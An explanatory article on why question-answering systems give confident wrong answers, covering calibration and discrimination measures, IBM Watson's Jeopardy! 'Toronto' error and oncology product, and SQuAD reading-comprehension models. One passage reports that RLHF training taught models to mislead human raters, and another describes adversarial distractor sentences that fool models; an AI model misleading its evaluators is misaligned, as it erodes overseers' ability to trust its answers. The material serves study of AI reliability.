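# Confident Wrong Answers from Question-Answering Systems, and How to Detect Them Without Constant Human Review

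## What confident wrong answers are and how they normally get noticed

A question-answering system is software that answers questions put in ordinary language. Early ones drew on databases that experts built by hand. LUNAR, which its makers demonstrated at a lunar science convention in 1971, answered only questions about the rocks from the Apollo missions. Quiz machines, voice assistants, the answer boxes on search pages and chatbots now answer questions on a far wider range of subjects. All of them sometimes return a false answer, usually as fast and in the same tone as a true one. A confident wrong answer is a false answer that reaches the reader with no sign of doubt, even if the software calculated that it was uncertain.

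### Three ways of producing an answer

Suppose someone asks, "How do you make a martini?" One kind of system searches a collection of documents for passages that share words with the question, scores them and returns the best one, perhaps a line from a bartenders' handbook. A large language model working alone writes a recipe word by word without looking anything up. It relies on patterns stored in its parameters during pretraining, when it learned to predict text from a large corpus. A combined system fetches pages from a search engine, then has a language model write an answer from them. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the lone model "parametric" and the model with a search engine "tool-augmented".

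How a system produces its answers affects how a reader can check them for errors. When a system picks a passage from a page, the reader can open the page and see whether the system took the passage out of context. When a model answers on its own, there is no source page to open. When a system combines the two by summarizing a page it found, the reader has to check both the page and the summary, because either may be wrong.

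Amazon's voice assistant Alexa once answered a question about martinis with a recipe of one part gin to six parts vermouth, according to an essay on "answer machines" by the design firm Big Medium. The standard recipe is the other way round, so the answer was on topic but wrong. A history of the cocktail glass would have been an unrelated answer, useless even if it were entirely true. Anyone who understands the question can spot an unrelated answer, but spotting the vermouth error takes some knowledge of drinks. A system whose failures shift from unrelated answers to on-topic but wrong ones therefore becomes harder to check even as it improves.

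### The score, the wording and the prose

Many systems compute a confidence score, an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, researchers can read off the probability that a language model assigns to each option letter and rescale the four probabilities to add up to one. They can also ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) used ten samples per question.

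Stated confidence is the certainty expressed in the answer, either as a percentage or in words such as "probably". It can differ widely from the score. Big Medium describes a bot that captioned photographs using a Microsoft image service. For one picture, the service returned 97% confidence in a dinosaur and 26% in a surfboard, and the caption put the dinosaur on the surfboard without expressing any doubt.

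A language model writes clear, well-ordered sentences whether or not the content is true, but people take the fluent prose as evidence that the answer is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which longer explanations raised people's trust in an answer but did not improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

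The word "hallucination" usually means a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. Yona and colleagues would narrow it to errors stated without suitable hedging, which would still include Alexa's martini error.

### Calibration

A confidence score is of little use unless it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

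Real scores spread over the whole range, so researchers sort answers into bins by score, measure the gap in each bin and take a weighted average. The result is the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that bin, and $n$ is the number across all $M$ bins. The share of right answers in the bin is $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and their average score, counting right and wrong answers, is $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. If we add 300 answers with a score of 60%, of which 186 (62%) are right, to the 100 answers above, the error is (100/400) × 0.20 + (300/400) × 0.02 = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

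The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the weights keep a bin with only a few answers from changing the total much. They also let a large, well-calibrated bin hide a small, badly calibrated one, as happened in the example. For risk-averse uses, the same text suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 20 points. Neither figure shows whether the system was overconfident or underconfident, because both use the absolute value of the gap.

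Current language models mostly err toward overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. Calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, put multiple-choice questions to models in seven languages. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across repeated answers, then hedging phrases, and finally percentages that the models wrote out. This ranking probably doesn't always hold, because Grimbly cites earlier work that often found written percentages better calibrated than internal probabilities in models trained on human ratings.

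### Discrimination

Good calibration is not enough to identify wrong answers. A system that is right 40% of the time and assigns 40% confidence to every answer has an expected calibration error of zero, but users can't tell from its scores which answers to distrust.

The 40% system lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1. In the 40% system every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

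A system can also separate right answers from wrong ones well but be poorly calibrated. If it attached 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one, it would be badly overconfident, yet rejecting answers below 98.5% would remove every error. An engineer could repair its calibration afterwards by mapping the scores to ones that better match the system's actual accuracy. This repair doesn't improve poor discrimination, because a mapping that keeps higher scores higher leaves the order of the answers unchanged, and the AUROC depends only on that order.

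Readers usually don't see the model's confidence score. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who saw only the models' ordinary explanations reached about 0.59 to 0.60. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all several generations old, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

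### Abstention, coverage and precision

Discrimination is useful when a system can abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by returning "I don't know". The writer John Gruber, who had asked Alexa the martini question, thought that "I don't know, go check Wikipedia" would have been a much better reply than the recipe he got.

In the simplest design, the software withholds any answer that scores below a set threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system chooses to answer, and precision is the share of those answers that are right. A system that answers 120 of 200 questions and gets 108 right has a coverage of 60% and a precision of 90%. Raising the threshold usually lowers coverage and raises precision. IBM's engineers plotted this tradeoff as a curve for their quiz machine, Watson. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model that refuses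 every question makes no mistakes but provides no answers. Training often encourages models to guess, because they lose nothing by guessing when the scoring rule treats a mistake and an abstention alike.

A confidence threshold strict enough to be useful can also discard many valid answers, depending on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated system with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Published AUROCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Tests on real systems can look worse than the simulation. Grimbly gave open models exam-style questions in English and 16 African languages. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, a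 model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding its English error rate.

### Where people catch errors

Every one of these measures uses accuracy, and to compute it somebody has to know which answers were right. Companies often promise that there will be "a human in the loop". In May 2026, Axios reported in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that with autonomous agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, it was becoming unclear "what the loop is and where exactly humans fit into it". This is a reporter's judgement, not a measured finding. A company can claim to have a human in the loop if it employs people for any one of at least four jobs: rating answers during training, reviewing an answer before release, reading it at the point of use, and complaining or correcting afterwards.

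Ratings given during training have the widest effect, because they change the model and so every later answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of post-training, people score or compare answers, and the training process shifts the model towards the ones they preferred. This pushes the model towards answers a knowledgeable person would accept, which matters most for questions that have no answer key, but it can also reward wrong answers that convince the raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that such training raised people's approval of answers but not necessarily the answers' correctness. On question answering, the evaluators' own error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come more from the ratings than from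 the training method.

A reviewer who reads every answer before release leaves the fullest record, because each answer is judged right or wrong, and the wrong ones are corrected before they do harm. Without a reviewer, the operator has only test results from before launch, on questions that somebody selected. Operators have ordinary reasons for going without one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the cost of human review and the difficulty of keeping pace with live systems. Axios adds that checking can use up the hours the tool saved. Even when an operator employs a reviewer, that person may not check the answers. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants and traced unchecked AI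 output mainly to a lack of accountability for monitoring it.

The person who asks a question is often the only one who sees the answer, and often asked because they did not know it. They know what they meant to ask, so they are well placed to reject an unrelated answer, but the evidence that they notice answers that are relevant but wrong is much less encouraging. When a program uses the answer instead, as when an agent looks up a figure and acts on it, no person is there to compare the answer with what was meant, so even an unrelated answer can go unnoticed.

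People who know an answer was wrong can tell the system or its makers through complaints and corrections, but such feedback is rare. *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 presses of the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, or 0.16%. In the same sessions, users repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times, so they were probably dissatisfied far more often than they pressed the button. In a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 0.6% of turns. A participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy to respond. Some users also find it hard to write a useful correction. *Feedback by Design* (2026) quotes one as saying, "Explaining why [a response is wrong] is hard."

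The corrections that users do give are valuable. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had language models revise flawed answers with and without a user's remark about the flaw. In real conversations, the larger model fixed 70% of the problems without the remark and 89% with it, while a smaller model went from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable because the judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) agreed only weakly with human annotators about what counted as fixed. Agreement was strong on a second set, in which the researchers had inserted the errors. One such error removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. On this set, the larger model improved from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller from 42.7% to 77.9%.

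A judge model is a poor substitute for feedback from an absent user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real conversations in which a revision made with the user's remark solved the problem and a revision made without it did not. The judge compared both revisions and chose the one that solved the problem in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

When nobody notices a wrong answer, the log looks the same as it would after a correct one, with a question, an answer and no further message. Ending there may even be normal after a correct answer. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, since satisfied users often just end the conversation.

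The number of complaints does not reliably show how often a system is wrong, because it also depends on how many errors readers notice and how many of those they report. Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, and readers notice one error in five and report one in fifty of those. The makers receive 20 complaints. If a new version is wrong 10% of the time but writes more persuasively, so that readers notice only one error in ten, the makers still receive 20 complaints even though the number of errors has doubled. To detect the difference, somebody has to sample the answers and check whether each is true. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that, after release, the results of such checks are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable.

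## IBM Watson on Jeopardy! and in cancer care

IBM built Watson to compete on *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show in which the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may answer each clue. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so guessing at everything is a losing strategy. IBM's engineers therefore needed a confidence score reliable enough to determine when Watson should stay silent. In February 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the best players in the show's history, but in the same match it wrongly answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities.

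### From clue to buzzer

Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, explain the design, which IBM named DeepQA. Before a game, the engineers loaded encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works onto Watson's computers, because the software had no access to the web during play. For each clue it then went through six steps:

1. It analysed the clue, looking among other things for a word that gives the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about chess. About 12% of clues have no such word. They may have only a pronoun, such as "it" or "this".
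2. It searched its sources in several ways and turned the results into several hundred candidate answers. For about 85% of questions the right answer was somewhere in the top 250. If the right answer was missing at this stage, no later step could supply it.
3. A quick, cheap round of scoring cut the list to about 100.
4. For each remaining candidate it searched again, this time with the candidate added to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence.
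5. It merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", then combined all the scores into a ranking and a confidence score.
6. If the confidence was above a threshold, Watson pressed the buzzer.

IBM used so many scorers because each one makes different mistakes. One clue asked for a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and Watson's search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford about as highly as Nixon. Another scorer compares the logical structure of the clue and the sentence, and it rates Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other scorers check dates or places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

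The engineers ran Watson on training questions with known answers and trained a machine-learning model to identify which patterns of scores accompanied right answers, so nobody had to decide by hand how far to trust each scorer. The model learned separate weights for different kinds of question, since a score that is crucial for a factual clue may be useless for a word puzzle. This training also produced the confidence score, which therefore depended on a large supply of questions with known answers.

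Watson's threshold for buzzing changed with the state of the game. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) describes a player with just under half the leader's score when the last ordinary clue comes up. That player may have to buzz even with a poor answer, because staying silent guarantees a loss.

### Precision and coverage

Ferrucci's team used two imaginary systems to show why confidence scores matter. Each gets 40 out of 100 questions right when it answers them all. The first has perfect confidence estimates, so every right answer scores higher than any wrong one. If it answers only the 50 questions it is surest of, it gets 40 right and 10 wrong, a precision of 80%. The second system's scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so choosing its surest 50 is like choosing 50 at random. About 20 of those are right, and its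 precision stays at about 40%.

The same comparison works at any coverage. If $c$ is the share of questions answered, the first system's precision is

$$\text{precision}(c) = \min\left(1, \frac{0.4}{c}\right)$$

The first system's curve stays at 100% accuracy up to 40% coverage, then falls to 40% accuracy when the system answers everything. The second system's curve is flat at 40% accuracy. The two systems have the same overall accuracy and differ only in discrimination, with an AUROC of 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

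Real systems fall in between. IBM's earlier question-answering system, PIQUANT, reached 47% precision on the 5% of *Jeopardy!* clues it was surest of, and 13% over all clues. A system based on plain text search got more clues right overall than one that looked up answers in a database, but its precision was barely higher on the clues it was surest of. The database system's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were right, but only on the few clues it could match to its records.

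Watson's target was based on the performance of human players. In nearly 2,000 past games, winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues with 85% to 95% precision. During his 74-game winning streak in 2004, Jennings averaged 62% of the clues at 92% precision. By 2010, Watson had reached about 85% precision at 70% coverage. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favors Watson, because a human winner's coverage includes only the clues on which that player beat two opponents to the buzzer, while Watson was tested without opponents.

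### The Toronto answer

Contestants can stay silent on an ordinary clue, but everyone has to write an answer in Final Jeopardy, the last clue of a game. In the game broadcast on February 15, 2011, the category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", using the question form the show requires. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway.

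David Ferrucci, who led the project, blamed the category title. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) reports his explanation that, in Watson's data, a title like "U.S. cities" often stood above answers that were not American cities, such as mayors or countries, so Watson had learned to treat titles as weak hints. In an IBM blog post summarized in *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011), Ferrucci added that Watson would have given more weight to the words "U.S. city" in the clue itself. He also pointed out that several American towns are called Toronto and that the Canadian one has a baseball team in the American League.

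The design of DeepQA makes this explanation plausible. The clue refers to its answer only as "its", so it seems to be one of the roughly 12% of clues that don't name a type of answer. Watson had geography scorers that could confirm that Beijing is an Asian city and Sydney is not, but these are of little help if the software doesn't treat "American city" as a requirement. Still, this explanation is a reconstruction after the event, and Good Morning America reported that IBM's developers were puzzled by the mistake.

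Reports also differ on how confident Watson was. Rashid gives about 30%. Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about the project, gives 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago in an article quoted in Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* (2019). Members of IBM's team gave almost the same figures, about 13% and 11%, at a university panel on the night of the broadcast, according to an attendee. The lower figures are probably right. The 30% figure may be a mix-up with an earlier clue in the same game, about objects stolen from a museum, which Watson answered correctly with 32% confidence.

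Watson lost only $947 when it answered "Toronto" in Final Jeopardy. Contestants wager before they see the clue, as Tesauro and colleagues explain, so the small wager can't be a sign that Watson knew it didn't know the answer, as Rashid's article claims. The score is a better explanation, because Watson had $36,681, more than three times as much as either opponent, with a second game still to play. Ferrucci's own comment, "Hold onto your money. Why take a risk?", fits this explanation.

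The question marks, however, were a real warning about this answer. Before the match, IBM had worried that a silly mistake could damage its brand. According to an article by Baker in Streets of Toronto, the team considered having Watson say "I don't know" when its confidence was low, but decided to have it add question marks instead. On an ordinary clue, Watson would have stayed silent with a confidence of 14%.

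The warning was probably accurate, though one answer can't establish that. A well-calibrated system is wrong about six times in seven when its confidence is 14%, so the error was consistent with the score. Chris Welty, another member of the team, told an audience that week that Watson was right half the time when it was 50% sure and wrong 20% of the time when it was 80% sure. The precision figures from 2010 also show that its scores separated good answers from bad ones. Final Jeopardy requires an answer, so Watson had to give one that its confidence threshold would otherwise have blocked.

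Time's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?* left out the warning. It printed the answer with a single question mark and did not mention low confidence. To someone who learned of the answer from that article, it would have looked like a confident mistake, even though Watson had marked it as a guess on the show.

### An adviser without an answer key

IBM wanted to use the technology in medicine, and in 2012 it agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, to train a system that recommends treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes how the product, Watson for Oncology, worked. A nurse or doctor entered a patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson". The system listed its top recommendation in green,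 alternatives in orange and treatments it advised against in red.

On the quiz show, the host ruled on each answer within seconds, and past games had given the engineers thousands of clues with official answers. Oncologists get no such rulings on their treatment decisions. A treatment's effect can take years to appear. A patient may do badly on the best drug available or well on a poor one, and nobody sees how the same patient would have done on the alternative. The accepted answer also changes. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer for Watson, said the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week.

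IBM had no answer key, so it trained the system on what the hospital's doctors would do. Reporters sat in on a session where three oncologists and five IBM engineers discussed what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer after six rounds of chemotherapy had failed. There was little evidence to go on. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," one of the doctors said, but they had to choose a colour anyway. A green recommendation could therefore rest on a large trial or on the preference of a few specialists. IBM also didn't train the system on whether patients lived or died after treatment.

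Watson for Oncology displayed medical studies beside its advice, which made the advice look better founded than it sometimes was. Its recommendations came from training by doctors, and a separate search found literature to go with them. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, described cases in which Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but showed him a study of patients whose cancer had. Kang could spot the mismatch because he knew the field, but he couldn't find out from the system why it had recommended the drug.

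### What IBM knew

In July 2018, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* described slides from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health. Norden reported that company specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage and an instruction not to give the drug to patients with serious bleeding.

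Doctors could tell this advice was wrong without waiting for the outcome, because it contradicted a printed warning. Checking advice against such warnings can catch some medical errors, even though the best treatment for a given patient may remain unknown. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came up in system testing and never reached a real patient, and the slides did not mention harm to patients.

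Norden put much of the blame on the training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on "synthetic" cases of patients they had made up. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and no statistician had advised on the numbers. The hospital defended the invented cases by saying that old patient records reflect old standards of care. That is a reasonable argument, and some outside experts agreed that invented cases could work if they were representative. But IBM executives were telling customers that the system had learned from real patients. As late as spring 2018, senior vice president John Kelly said it had "ingested" the hospital's historic patients and results.

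Doctors complained loudly to IBM about Watson for Oncology, and one at a Florida hospital told the company, "We can't use it for most cases." Norden's slides circulated widely among Watson Health's managers. Other hospitals deciding whether to buy the product, or how far to trust it, heard a much more favourable account. In June 2017, the month of Norden's first presentation, Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, told STAT that physicians would revolt if she took the product away.

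### Agreement with doctors

Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, or how often its advice matched the decisions of a hospital's own doctors, usually a tumour board (a group of specialists who discuss each case). *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the doctors' choice was in either of Watson's top two categories, "Recommended" or "For consideration". This is a generous test, because a system can raise its score by listing more treatments for consideration.

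Agreement varied widely between places. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites agreement of 93% for breast cancer and 81% for colon cancer at a hospital in India. In a Thai study, agreement on past cases ranged from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer. A Danish hospital found only about 33% agreement and decided not to buy the system. Cost was the main reason for disagreement in China, and South Korea's national insurance system didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer, so some of the disagreement had nothing to do with medical error.

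High agreement doesn't establish accuracy either. Suppose each patient has one best treatment, the board finds it in 80% of cases, and Watson agrees with the board in 90%. Watson is right in 70% of cases if the board is right whenever they differ, and in 90% if Watson is right whenever they differ. The concordance figure is the same either way, so only an independent standard could distinguish the two.

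Agreement can also be high because the doctors are following the advice. Scientific American reports that at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The manager who described this thought it was a great benefit, and he may well have been right, since without Watson patients would have relied on generalists with little training in cancer. But these doctors were also the least able to notice a bad recommendation.

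A trial that assigned some patients to doctors with Watson and others to doctors without it could have shown whether the advice helped on average, though not whether any single recommendation was right. Norden argued in public that such a trial was unnecessary, comparing it to a randomized trial of parachutes. But in his slides he wrote that the design of the concordance studies left little chance of an unfavourable result, and that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" for a product already on sale.

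In response to the 2018 report, IBM said that 230 hospitals were using the product and that it had improved it through "continuous feedback from clients", with 11 software releases in the past year. In August, after the Wall Street Journal found that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, Kelly published a post accusing some news coverage of distorting and ignoring facts (Healthcare IT News, *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*). In 2022, IBM sold the Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners for about $1 billion, roughly a quarter of what it had spent on the business.

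## Reading-comprehension models that answered unanswerable questions

Watson could decline to answer an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue, but most reading-comprehension models built between 2016 and 2018 always answered a question with a phrase from the passage they were given, even if the passage did not contain the answer. These models are now obsolete, but the cause of their errors is easy to understand, and something similar has reappeared in the training of current language models.

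### A test in which every question had an answer

Researchers compared the models on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe paying online workers to read a paragraph, write up to five questions about it in their own words and highlight the shortest piece of text that answered each one. Every answer is therefore a span, an unbroken run of words from the paragraph. The answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?", for example, is "gravity".

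SQuAD is usually scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when the model's answer shares some words with the official one. A wrong answer scored zero, the same as no answer, so the scoring gave engineers no reason to build a model that could abstain.

Lee, Salant and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering*, built a model that makes the choice among spans explicit. It lists every span of up to 30 words, of which a 100-word passage has 2,565. A neural network gives each span $a$ a score $s_a$, based on the passage and the question. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

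$$P(a) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{s_{a'}}}$$

The denominator sums over all the spans, so their probabilities add up to one, and the model returns the most probable span. Many competing models scored the start and end of the answer separately but normalized those scores in the same way, so they also always returned a span.

Suppose the question is "Who designed the bridge?" Passage A reads, "Ellen Hart designed the bridge. Tom Reed opened it in 1932." Passage B reads, "Ellen Hart opened the bridge. Tom Reed painted it in 1932." Only passage A has the answer. With made-up scores, and only three candidate spans to keep the sums short, the result might be:

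| Span | Score in A | Score in B | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen Hart | 8 | 2 | 84.4% |
| Tom Reed | 6 | 0 | 11.4% |
| 1932 | 5 | −1 | 4.2% |

Every score in passage B is six points lower, which could have served as a warning. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the model returns "Ellen Hart" with 84.4% confidence for both passages. That percentage measures how likely the span is compared with the other spans, assuming one of them is right.

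The raw scores were not a reliable warning either. *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (Clark and Gardner, 2017) compared a model's scores across paragraphs. For "How many tree species are in the rainforest?", the model scored "1,160,000", an area in square miles, above the correct "1,100". Clark and Gardner suggest that a model trained only on paragraphs with answers learns to rely on shortcuts, such as picking any number for a "how many" question, which work fairly well when an answer is certain to be there.

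### Adding a sentence and deleting words

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for such shortcuts by adding one misleading sentence to the end of a paragraph. To write the sentence, a program changed some names, numbers or adjectives in the question, then combined the altered question with a fake answer of the right type from a list. Online workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. One paragraph named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, a leading model changed its answer from Elway to Jeff Dean.

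Across 16 published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This test was harsh because the researchers tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the most damaging one. When they picked a single sentence at random, the models' average was still about 47, while people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

Jia and Liang measured accuracy but did not report confidence. These models return whichever span scores highest, and in 96.6% of the failures they analysed, that span was in the added sentence. A sentence that merely resembled the question could therefore outscore the one that answered it. Retraining raised one model's F1 on the altered paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers moved the added sentence to the beginning and used different fake answers. The retrained model then scored 39.2, against 34.3 without retraining.

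Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, kept the passage unchanged and cut words from the question. Their program repeatedly removed the word that contributed least to the model's confidence, until it could cut no more without changing the model's answer span. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", rose from 0.78 to 0.91. SQuAD questions shrank to 2.27 words on average, with only a slight fall in confidence. People shown the shortened versions of 200 questions had an F1 score of 31.72, compared with 80.58 for people shown the originals.

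The model answered those 200 questions correctly, but the experiment showed that its confidence score hardly depended on whether a question could still be answered. One passage described where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. With the word "Broncos" removed from the question, nobody could tell which team it was about, but the model's confidence stayed around 0.9. The model's training had rewarded high confidence on complete questions and had never included a question that called for low confidence.

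The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it for spreading its probability over many spans when the question was a meaningless fragment. Accuracy on normal questions didn't fall, and the program could now shorten questions only to an average of 4.97 words. This is an improvement, though five words are often still too few to make sense.

### SQuAD 2.0 and the "no answer" option

In both experiments, programs had produced the odd inputs. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, instead had people write ordinary questions that a paragraph could not answer, even though it contained a tempting wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. When asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", a reader might be tempted to answer the Bald Eagle Protection Act.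 The researchers combined 53,775 such questions with the existing SQuAD questions to make SQuAD 2.0.

The researchers trained and tested models that could abstain. The best had an F1 score of 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people. The same design had reached 85.8 on the original SQuAD. A program that always abstained would score 48.9, because 48.9% of the test questions had no answer. About half of the models' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the tempting phrase in the passage. Of 100 questions labeled unanswerable that the researchers checked, 7 did have an answer.

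Readers could have noticed these errors by checking the paragraph, but had little chance if they saw only the extracted phrase. Researchers found the errors by writing questions they already knew to be answerable or unanswerable from the paragraph. The models' developers learned of the errors quickly because SQuAD 2.0 became the main version on the public leaderboard.

The fix was to add "no answer" to the list of candidates. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) describes an early version with a single "no answer" score, learned during training. From examples without an answer, the model learns to score spans below it. In the bridge example, suppose the "no answer" score is 4. In passage A, "Ellen Hart" keeps a probability of 83.1% and "no answer" gets 1.5%. The low raw scores in passage B now affect the result, so "no answer" gets 86.2% and "Ellen Hart" falls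 to 11.7%.

Google's language model *BERT* (2018) calculated a separate "no answer" score $s_{\text{null}}$ for each question and passage. It returned its best span only if

$$s_{\text{best}} > s_{\text{null}} + \tau$$

BERT's developers chose the threshold $\tau$ that gave the best F1 score on the development set. BERT beat the previous best system on SQuAD 2.0 by 5.1 points, and later models exceeded the human score.

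The threshold worked well on the benchmark partly because the same workers wrote the practice and test questions under the same instructions, and about the same share of each set was unanswerable. Real questions are less uniform, and *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) found that models that had passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0 still struggled with naturally occurring unanswerable questions. *Meta Answering for Machine Reading* (Börschinger, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2019) used Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia pages. For 51% of the questions, the page had no accepted answer.

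Börschinger and colleagues asked five people to choose among a model's candidate answers or abstain, showing them only a little text around each candidate. The people answered when they should have abstained more often than the model did, so a human reviewer with a short extract may not be much of a safeguard. Flaws in the dataset account for some of these errors. One answer counted as an error gave 3 September as the date when the United Kingdom entered the Second World War, which is correct.

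Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a BERT model trained on SQuAD with questions from news, trivia and web searches. When its confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other material, so one threshold could not suit both. Training on SQuAD 2.0 made almost no difference. Adding a small second model helped. It learned to predict the first model's mistakes from passage length, answer length and the top five probabilities, using training data that included some questions from outside SQuAD. With 80% of answers correct, the system could answer 56% of questions, up from 48% without the second model. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed it to answer 75%.

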